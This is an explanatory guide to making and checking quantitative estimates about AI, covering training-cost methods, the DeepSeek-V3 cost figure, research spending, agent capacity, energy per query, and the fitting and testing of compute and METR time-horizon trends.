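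Shared errors matter less in comparisons. If a researcher prices two training runs at $2 per chip-hour and the true price was $3, both cost estimates are a third too low, but the ratio between them is still right.

### Does splitting a problem up improve the answer?

Psychologists and forecasting researchers have tested whether splitting an estimate into parts makes it more accurate. They used other kinds of question, and found that the answer depends on the question. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) expected splitting to help only when the value was extreme and people were very unsure of it. When they reanalysed two published studies, splitting had improved accuracy on the nine problems of that kind, but not on the other six. Their own experiments, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates, showed the same pattern. This is probably because someone who already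 has a fair idea of the total gains little by replacing it with several poorer guesses, whose errors multiply.

Groups can also benefit from splitting a problem up. Navajas and collaborators analysed more than 1,000 online discussions in which small groups estimated quantities. In their first study, with 500 participants, groups that split the problem up more had smaller errors. Better estimators might simply like to split problems up, so in a second study, with 240 participants, the researchers told some groups to do so and others to combine their first guesses. The groups that split the problem were more accurate.

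The evidence is less encouraging for estimates of work time. *Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks* (1997) concluded that the best level of detail may depend on the task, the person and how the question is asked.

None of these experiments involved trends researchers or AI, but training costs resemble the problems on which splitting helped, because they run to many millions of dollars and few people have an intuitive sense of their size. The results give less support for splitting a quantity that an official already knows to within 20%, such as next year's budget for an existing programme.

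### Renting chips or buying them

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) describes the methods that researchers now commonly use to estimate training costs. The simplest multiplies the number of chip-hours by a rental price. Another starts with the purchase price of the chips, servers and network equipment, calculates how much value they lost during the training run, and adds the cost of electricity.

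To calculate the lost value, Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware depreciates as fast as newer chips improve in performance per dollar, by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip is then worth 72% of its price after one year. For a run that is short compared with the life of the chips,

cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Suppose that a chip, with its share of the server and network, is worth $30,000 when training starts. It loses about $1.10 an hour. For a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, with 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, a researcher could then give three quite different costs:

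| Meaning of "cost" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renting the chips | 2.788 million hours × $2.00 | $5.6 million |
| Value the chips lost | 2.788 million hours × $1.10 | $3.1 million, plus electricity |
| Buying the chips | 2,048 chips × $30,000 | $61 million |

The $30,000 is only an illustration, but the paper's results show the same pattern. Across the models it studied, cost estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average as those based on lost value. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated $40 million in lost value and electricity, but $800 million to buy the hardware, which is what a government would have to pay if it wanted its own cluster.

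The rental method tends to overestimate costs for developers that own their chips or have a private deal with a cloud company. The purchase method needs prices that may not exist. Google has never sold its own AI chips, so Cottier and colleagues made one estimate from manufacturing costs and another from the prices of similar Nvidia chips. For one generation, the two estimates were about $2,200 and $12,100, and they used the geometric mean. Their purchase method also leaves out the data centre building, its staff and maintenance, and the interest on any loan.

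When applied to a final training run, neither method covers research staff, failed runs, experiments or data purchases. For four models, Cottier and colleagues tried to include all of these except data purchases. They assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much computing in total as its final run. On that assumption, staff pay, including company shares, made up 29 to 49% of the development cost, and electricity only 2 to 6%. The staff figures are rough because the researchers had to guess each person's time from lists of contributors.

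The choice of method affects the estimated growth rate much less. Costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year by the purchase method and 2.5 by the rental method. An error that doubles every cost estimate raises the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek used the rental method, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, to get its widely quoted cost of $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also leaves out staff costs.

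DeepSeek's cost figure is correct for what it covers, though the price per chip-hour is less certain than the number of chip-hours. The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* came within about 10% of DeepSeek's chip-hours but imply a cost of $2.9 million. Nearly all of the difference from DeepSeek's figure comes from a lower price, about $1.16 per chip-hour.

Readers soon compared the figure with costs that covered other things. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) put it at one fiftieth of the cost of comparable models, and named OpenAI's GPT-4o as the direct competitor. A like-for-like comparison gives a much smaller gap. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute at between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On H100 chips at 30% utilisation and $2 an hour, that much compute would cost $19 million to $94 million, or 3 to 17 times DeepSeek's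 figure.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a decision framework for governments, has since included the $5.576 million figure in a table of models and their costs. The same column lists $0.53 million for another Chinese model, MiniMax-M1, a figure that covers only the model's reinforcement learning. The table labels that entry correctly, but an official who skimmed the column could easily conclude that a national model costs between half a million and six million dollars.

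*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports how long each stage took instead of giving a dollar figure. It cites DeepSeek's number as an example of the usual practice. One late stage needed about 18 hours of computing per round of tests but stretched over several days because the cluster was unstable. A cost based only on the successful chip-hours would miss those delays.

### Research spending beyond the final run

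OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that roughly $500 million of this, or about 10%, went to the final training runs of all the models OpenAI released over about a year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

The $5 billion is partly a guess. News reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would make the actual research spending $2 billion. Assuming one year would put the share for final runs at about 12%, and three years at about 8%, so the conclusion hardly depends on this choice. The reports drew on investor documents from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. As a check, Epoch AI noted that OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue that year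 and reportedly made a large loss, so its total spending must have been well above $4 billion.

One company in one year could be unusual. In January 2026, however, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed their spending on research computing. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs and compared the three companies:

| Company | Period | Research computing | Share for final runs |
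|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain. It depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers the share to about 12%, but that is a little too low because the total still includes the research behind those models.

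By these figures, research computing cost 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed 1.2 to 4 times, but they were estimating the work behind a single model, mostly from evidence about older ones. The newer figures cover all of a company's research in a year, including work for later models. They also measure spending, and because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, the ratio in computing operations is probably smaller.

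The difference between these costs matters for policy because it affects how easily others can catch up. Denain and Wu point out that a company could skip much of the experimentation by learning what works from the leaders. Final runs should then make up a larger share of its spending. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

### Adding up a company's accounts

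In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated whether OpenAI made money while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. They estimated revenue of about $6 billion and costs of $4 billion for the computing that served users, $1 billion for staff, $0.5 billion for sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion for administration. On these estimates, OpenAI roughly broke even before research costs.

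In a sum, the largest item contributes most of the error in dollars. A 20% error in the cost of computing is $0.8 billion, more than sales, marketing and administration together. Subtracting one large number from another of similar size also makes the result very uncertain. The median estimate of the operating margin was −5% of revenue, with a 90% interval of −30% to 10%, so OpenAI could have made either a small profit or a loss. It is clearer that OpenAI spent far more on research in the four months before GPT-5's release, about $5 billion, than the $2 billion left from its revenue after paying for computing.

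An unclear definition of marketing can lead to counting a cost twice. One report said OpenAI had spent $2 billion on sales and marketing in the first half of 2025, nearly double its spending in all of 2024, but an earlier report had put the 2024 figure at $300 million. Sevilla and his co-authors concluded that the $2 billion probably included the cost of computing for free users, which they had already counted elsewhere in their estimate. In March 2026 they lowered their marketing figure for that reason, raised their computing figure, and published a note of both changes.

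### How many AI agents could run

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates how many AI agents future chips could support. Li and Bye count one continuously running session of a model as one agent. They started with projected shipments for 2025 to 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits production of AI chips. From these, they calculated the number of chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 that manufacturers could make, and multiplied it by the number of agents each chip can run.

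The estimate was about 1.9 billion agents at once with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheap to run. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour week, so these agents would work as many hours as about 8 billion full-time workers. The same chips would support only 30 to 170 million agents with the most capable models, according to *The Epoch Brief*. The choice of model can therefore change the estimate more than 60-fold.

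The number of agents per chip also depends on how fast each must work. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding sessions and adds agents until the system misses a target for speed or delay. A lower speed target allows more agents. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300, against 1.4 for the older H200. Nvidia tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200, so tuning may explain some of the gap.

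A reader can check the number of chips. At 57.5 agents each, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 3.4 million GB300s and similar GB200s at the end of 2025. These made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the total was equivalent to about 8.5 million GB300s. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times a year. Two more years at that rate would bring the total to about 57 million. This is within a factor of two of the 33 million needed, which is good agreement for such rough inputs.

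The other input, the number of agents per unit of computing power, will go out of date sooner. Li found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so this ratio rose about 1.8-fold. A figure measured in mid-2026 may well be too low for the end of 2027.

Demand is a harder problem. Li and Bye calculated that if only a fifth of the computing generated revenue at current prices, their main estimate would imply revenue of $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Extending the recent fivefold annual growth in leading developers' revenue gives about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Demand would have to grow faster, prices would have to fall, or many of the agents would never run.

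The 1.9 billion is thus an upper bound on capacity, since it assumes that every chip runs a cheap model without pause. Converting agents into workers by counting hours also ignores whether the agents can do the work. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) had made that limit explicit a year earlier in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which estimated that OpenAI could deploy tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks.

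### Energy per ChatGPT query

For some time, many people cited 3 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity as the energy needed for one ChatGPT query. Early in 2025, Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* replaced this with an estimate of 0.3 Wh for a typical text query to GPT-4o. The calculation has three steps:

- **Computation:** 2 FLOP × 100 billion active parameters × 500 tokens of output = 10¹⁴ FLOP.
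- **Chip time:** an H100 at 10% of its peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second needs about one second.
- **Energy:** 1,500 watts, including the server and cooling, × 70% average power × one second = 1,050 watt-seconds, or 0.29 Wh.

The older estimate assumed 2,000 tokens of output and 175 billion parameters, and these two differences from Epoch AI's assumptions alone account for a factor of seven. Epoch AI thought 2,000 tokens, about 1,500 words, was far longer than a typical answer. It assumed 500 tokens, which was still deliberately high, as one study of chatbot conversations had found an average of about 260. With other plausible assumptions, its result ranged from 0.1 to 4 Wh. A query with 200 pages of attached text could take almost 40 Wh.

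The second and third steps rest on the assumption that a chip running at 10% of its peak speed still draws 70% of its peak power. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula for training emissions in which speed and power fall together. Utilisation then cancels out, because a chip that works half as fast takes twice as long at half the power. Under that assumption, the estimate for Epoch AI's query would be 0.04 Wh, seven times lower. The difference would be smaller for training, which uses chips more fully.

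OpenAI and Google later published their own figures. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average query used about 0.34 Wh. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed the number but noted that much was missing, such as which models or kinds of query the average covered. In August, Google gave 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini models (Ritchie, 2025, *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*).

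Both figures are close to 0.3 Wh, closer than Epoch AI could have expected given its own range. Some luck was probably involved, because Epoch AI had chosen high values for several inputs. If typical answers were shorter than it assumed, something else must have used more energy than expected. The three figures also describe different things: a typical query, an average and a median. A few very long queries can raise an average a lot but barely change the median.

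Google also reported that its median prompt had used 33 times as much energy a year earlier, or about 8 Wh. If ChatGPT's energy use fell in a similar way, the old figure of 3 Wh may have been reasonable when it first appeared. Energy use per prompt changes so fast that any estimate should state the date it applies to. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, but that includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so it doesn't show that queries became less efficient.

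A figure per query isn't enough to answer questions about the electricity grid either. At 0.3 Wh each, the billion ChatGPT messages sent each day needed about 12.5 megawatts. Ostrovsky puts all AI computing in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, over a thousand times as much. That total includes training, other companies' AI, and agents, which use far more energy than chatbots. An adviser who quoted only the chatbot figure could leave a minister badly unprepared to decide on power stations.

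### When a factor of three is enough

Officials often need a number before anyone has published it. An adviser who can make a Fermi estimate can give them a rough figure in the meantime, which is often precise enough. Epoch AI's energy estimate, for example, came out months before either company's disclosure.

An estimate accurate to within a factor of three is enough to reject any claim that differs from it by much more than that. In 2024, the *Washington Post* published a figure for the electricity needed to write a 100-word email with ChatGPT. *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use*, by hauntsaninja, reports that this figure was about 140 Wh, or 175 times an estimate of 0.8 Wh from the developers of GPT-3, an older model. A policy based on 140 Wh would be a mistake whether the true value is 0.1 or 1 Wh.

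Suppose a minister asks whether $10 million would pay for a national model like DeepSeek-V3. Renting chips for the final run would take about $5.6 million. Cottier and colleagues multiply the cost of the final run by 1.2 to 4 to account for experiments, which brings computing to between $7 million and $22 million. If staff make up 29 to 49% of the total, the project would cost roughly $9 million to $44 million. These ratios come from only four models, all by experienced developers, so a careful adviser would widen the range to perhaps $7 million to $60 million. The adviser could still say that $1 million is far too little and $200 million is enough. But $10 million is near the bottom of the range, so the adviser would have to find out how many experiments the team expected to run and how many people it would have to hire.

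## Fitting trend lines and testing them

A spreadsheet can fit a trend line through a set of estimates in seconds. Most of the skill is in choosing which points to include and checking how much the result would change under other reasonable choices.

### The standard fit

The researcher takes the logarithm of the quantity and regresses it on the date. For training compute C and a date x in years, the model is

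log C = a + b × x + error

Least squares finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, so the doubling time in months is 12 × 0.301 / b. A slope of 0.6 gives a doubling time of six months.

The slope of a trend line depends on which systems are in the dataset. Researchers often use the bootstrap to estimate how much. For a dataset of 40 models, a computer draws 40 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and fits a line to the draw. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 90% of the slopes form a 90% confidence interval.

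That interval describes the slope. It is much too narrow as a forecast for the next model, because individual models scatter around the line. The usual formulas show the difference. On the logarithmic scale, the 90% interval for the line extends either side by

1.7 × s × √(1/n + d² / (n × v))

and the interval for a single new model by

1.7 × s × √(1 + 1/n + d² / (n × v))

where s is the typical scatter of models around the line, n is the number of models, v is the variance of their dates, and d is the distance in years from the middle of the data to the date of the forecast. The extra 1 in the second formula is the scatter of the new model itself.

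Suppose a researcher fits a trend line to models spread evenly over four years and finds a slope of 0.6 and a scatter of 0.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about three). The forecast is for one year after the data end, so d is 3 and v is 1.33.

| 90% interval for | With 40 models | With 160 models |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 5.0 to 7.5 months | 5.5 to 6.7 months |
| Height of the line one year ahead | within a factor of 2.4 | within a factor of 1.5 |
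| Compute of a single new model then | within a factor of 8 | within a factor of 7 |

Quadrupling the data halves the uncertainty about the doubling time but hardly improves the forecast for a single model. An official who asks how fast compute is growing needs the first row, while one who asks whether anyone will cross a legal threshold next year needs the last. The number of developers also matters for the second question, because if 20 developers release models, one of those models will probably land above the top of the range.

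### Which systems are on the chart

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time came from about 15 systems, which Amodei and Hernandez plotted in 2018. Training compute had risen 300,000-fold since 2012. With 123 systems, Sevilla and colleagues found slower growth:

| Models | Period | Number | Doubling time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Ordinary-sized | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
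| Large-scale | late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The larger dataset showed a split that 15 points were too few to reveal. From late 2015, a few companies trained models with roughly 100 times as much compute as other models of the same date. If a small sample begins with ordinary models in 2012 and ends with high-compute models such as AlphaGo Zero, a single trend line fitted to it includes the gap between the two groups in its growth rate.

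A rough calculation suggests that the jump explains nearly all the disagreement. Ordinary-sized models grew by 0.63 orders of magnitude a year. At a doubling time of 3.4 months, a 300,000-fold rise takes 5.2 years. Spreading a jump of two orders of magnitude over that period adds 0.38 a year, for a total of 1.02 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 3.5 months.

The choice of models can also lead researchers to underestimate growth. In 2021 Lyzhov argued that growth in compute had stalled, because compute had risen only 1.5-fold from the largest model of 2017, AlphaGo Zero, to the largest of 2020, GPT-3. Starting from a record-setting model like AlphaGo Zero makes later growth look slow.

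For the 2022 study, Sevilla and colleagues also selected "milestone" systems, which had to be historically influential, improve on the state of the art or have more than 1,000 citations. They used their own judgement for new papers, which had had little time to collect citations. They also decided by intuition which models counted as large-scale, then found a statistical threshold to match. They report that other thresholds gave similar trends, but warn that with only 16 large models, the slower growth might be noise. A single line through all 79 models from 2016 to 2022 gives a doubling time of 6.7 months, with an interval of 4.9 to 10.0. Its R² is 0.33, so the date accounts for only a third of the variation in (log) compute.

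Epoch AI has since revised its estimate for frontier models to growth of four to five times a year, or a doubling every five to six months. That rate is close to the 2022 estimate for ordinary-sized models and much faster than the one for large models.

Choosing the trend line's start date is another kind of selection. It made little difference in the 2022 study, where the doubling time for all models is 5.6 months from 2010 and 5.7 months from 2012, but it matters a great deal in METR's data on capabilities.

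### How METR fits a time horizon

Capability has no natural unit, as compute does, so METR measures it by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, ranging from picking out a file, which takes seconds, to software projects that take many hours. METR timed skilled people as they attempted most of the tasks. It then tested 12 frontier models released since 2019, and each model made about eight attempts at each task.

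For every model, they fitted a curve for the probability p of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The steepness β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The study estimates a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and finds that 80% horizons are typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold gap implies a β of 0.86, in which case o3 would succeed on 80% of 22-minute tasks and about 22% of eight-hour tasks. These times measure how difficult tasks are for people, not how long the model works, and models are often several times faster.

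The second step is the standard fit, which regresses the logarithm of the horizon on the release date. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Their bootstrap drew task families first, then tasks within them, then attempts. Tasks in one family tend to be easy or hard together, so drawing tasks as though they were unrelated would have made the interval too narrow.

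The interval for any one model's horizon is far wider than the interval for the slope. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The slope is more certain because an unusually hard set of tasks shifts the whole line without changing its slope much, as a shared error in costs does.

These intervals account for chance in which tasks METR used and how the attempts went. They treat the human times as exact, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks in its later suite. Among the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five. ErnestScribbler (2026) added this uncertainty to the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The doubling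 time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift all horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test one possible bias. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the slope of the trend line would be wrong.

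Equal multiples of task length may also represent unequal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line on the logarithmic scale. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but frontier models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, which may account for some of the fast growth in that period.

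Unlike most work, the tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed had no background in the project. On a small set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A "two-hour" task is one that takes a capable newcomer two hours, and an adviser who leaves that out will mislead an official about what the model can replace.

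### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Since an easy benchmark can't separate the leading models, the Epoch Capabilities Index links 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on more than one. Suppose model A scores 90% on an old benchmark and 40% on a new one, and model B, tested only on the new one, scores 70%. B is probably more capable, and would probably have scored above 90% on the old one. With enough overlaps, Epoch AI can compare models that have no benchmark in common.

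Each benchmark has its own S-shaped curve, like the curves used to infer compute from scores but with the index in place of compute. If the curve is steep, models go from failing to passing over a short stretch of the index, so the benchmark soon becomes useless for telling them apart. A benchmark with a shallow curve can tell models apart over a wider range.

The index has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and a version of GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. An analyst can say that it is further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 was above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not that it is 16% more capable than GPT-5.

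In the same month, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. The old method found the best-fitting scores and put ranges around them, so someone comparing two models could only say whether their ranges overlapped. The new method is Bayesian. It starts with a probability distribution for each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, then updates them all together from the results. This produces a large set of plausible combinations of these values. The probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of combinations in which it has the higher capability. Bogaart and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

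A change in method can create a false trend, so analysts should recalculate old values with the new method before comparing them with new ones. When Epoch AI did this, scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, which is small compared with the five-point gap between Fable 5.2 and the previous record.

A high score on the index does not establish how good a model is at a given job. According to its *Publications*, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

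### Whether the rate changed, or the instrument

In January 2026 METR replaced its first set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.0, with version 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and altering 53. METR then remeasured 14 models. The table gives doubling times for each version and starting year, and the yearly growth implied by the version 1.1 doubling times.

| Line starts in | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Growth per year (1.1) |
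|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 2019 figure for version 1.1 uses old measurements for the earliest models, which METR could not easily run again.

Within a column, the growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. Progress may have sped up, or somebody may have chosen the window after seeing the data, since a noisy series will always contain some stretch that is faster than the rest. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006. An analyst who searched all 12 models for one that far from the line would have had about a 7% chance of finding one by luck. The later measurements are better evidence of a faster rate because nobody had seen them when o3 came out.

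A more careful test fits one line, then two lines that meet at a breakpoint, and checks whether the second fit is better by more than chance would explain. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method behind the index, uses a single breakpoint and notes that real accelerations may be more gradual. In November 2026, METR tested for a change at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The interval excludes 1, which supports some acceleration, but the size is very uncertain. Epoch AI saw hints of a slowdown in chip sales since 2024 but did not announce one, because the change was not statistically significant and might have been a lull between generations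 of chips.

The growth rate changes across a row of the table, although the models are much the same. Under version 1.1, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) measured the difference by regressing the logarithm of the new horizon on the logarithm of the old one for seven systems. If the new version multiplied every horizon by the same amount, the slope would be 1 and doubling times would not change. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling on the old scale therefore becomes a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, and doubling times shrink by a factor of 1.206. A doubling time of 165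 days would become 137 days, near METR's 131.

Seven points are few, and some affect the slope much more than others. METR's January announcement also lists seven models with both measurements, and the same regression on those gives a slope of 1.26. Removing the two versions of GPT-4, which are closely related models from 2023, lowers the slope to 1.03, so most of the change of scale comes from those two. For models released since 2025, an analyst could reasonably treat version 1.1 as raising horizons by about a fifth and otherwise leaving the scale unchanged, though the five remaining points can't establish that firmly. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 systems with both measurements.

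### Whether the points are independent

Regression formulas and the simple bootstrap assume that data points are independent. Two versions of GPT-4, or 20 horizons measured on the same tasks, provide less information than the same number of independent points.

Costa audited the public record up to August 2026 to see how far this problem extends. The audit covers 62 systems, 12 benchmark versions and 71 quantitative results, 52 of which (73%) come from METR's time horizon programme. To measure this concentration, Costa calculates an effective number of sources by squaring each source's share of the results, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. The answer is 1.85, so the record is about as varied as if two sources had each supplied half the results. If METR's tasks favour some kinds of model, the record contains little other data that would reveal it.

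The audit also found that only seven of the 62 systems have both a compute estimate and a time horizon, which researchers need to relate the two. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems lack a compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample, and none of the 35 open-weight systems has a time horizon. Because companies choose what to disclose, the systems with missing figures probably differ from the rest, and a line fitted to the seven complete ones may not describe the others. This matters for compute thresholds because an analyst has very few recent data points for telling an official what a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can do.

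Costa picked the 62 systems for this analysis and says they are not a census, so the percentages describe only the sample. The choice of data also explains part of the gap. Costa used horizons from version 1.1, but METR had measured several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, according to the log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A researcher could recover some of those points by converting between versions, but the conversion would add uncertainty.

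### What could stop the growth

A fitted line doesn't show when a trend will end. An S-shaped curve looks exponential in its early part, and METR declines to fit one because small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. Researchers have to infer the limits from knowledge of what the growth depends on.

Money is the easiest constraint to check. Training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, and chip performance per dollar about 1.49-fold, so spending on the largest runs has to grow 5 / 1.49, or 3.4-fold, a year. Companies are keeping up for now. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. But GPT-4.5's final run, early in 2025, cost around $390 million. After five years of 3.4-fold growth, a single run would cost about $170 billion, 34 times what OpenAI spent on all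 its research computing in 2024. A company may spend that much, but an analyst who extends the compute trend to 2030 should at least tell the reader that the forecast assumes this spending.

An estimate of when growth must stop is only as reliable as the trend it extends. Sevilla and colleagues describe a 2022 report in which Lohn and Musser projected training costs using OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and concluded that such growth could not last. With a six-month doubling time, costs would take nearly twice as long to reach any given ceiling.

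For capabilities, the limits are harder to state because some factors speed progress up. Kwa and colleagues expected slower growth in compute to hold the trend back, but expected training for agents and the automation of AI research to accelerate it. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been raising their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly from a low base, and can't keep doing so once it takes up a sizeable share of their compute.

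### How extrapolations have fared

Enough time has passed to check the compute trends against later models. AlphaGo Zero came out in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020, 31 months later. At a 3.4-month doubling time, the record for training compute should have risen more than 500-fold over that period, but it rose 1.5-fold. The 2022 trend line for large models was too low. It ended at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP early in 2022, and extending it 41 months at its doubling time of 9.9 months gives 1.4 × 10²⁵ for July 2025. Grok 4, released that month, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 35 times as much. Some of that gap is to be expected, because Grok 4 is a record and not a typical model. But even the fastest rate inside the study's interval, a doubling every 7.7 months, gives only 3.2 × 10²⁵. The interval allowed for noise in 16 data points, and the true rate turned out to be outside it.

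METR's 2025 forecast has a similar record. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in mid-2029. Extending their trend line back from that point gives the horizon it implied for early February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. An analyst could also have projected forward from o3's measured horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025, using one of several doubling times.

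| Basis | Horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR's 2025 line | 2.6 hours |
| From o3, doubling every 207 days (METR, 2025) | 5.4 hours |
| From o3, doubling every 135 days (the rate during 2025) | 9 hours |
| From o3, doubling every 89 days (METR's rate since 2024) | 20 hours |
| Measured | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

The long-run line was too low by a factor of more than four. The most accurate was the 135-day rate that ryan_greenblatt (2025) had reported the previous August in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. METR had suggested in 2025 that the trend might have sped up since 2024, but it had data on only seven frontier models from that period and put little confidence in the faster rate.

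Predictions of a sudden acceleration had been no more reliable. In the same post, ryan_greenblatt recalled reasonable arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached two hours and 17 minutes.

One case allows a direct comparison between an expert's judgement and a trend forecast. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon that any AI model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra suspected that recent progress had been faster than the trend and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By March, Cotra thought that both the trend's figure and the January median were far too low, and guessed that the true value would pass 100 hours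 by December (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By that estimate, the January forecast had adjusted the trend in the right direction but by too little. This case covers only one forecaster and one quantity, so it can't show that experts generally improve on trends.

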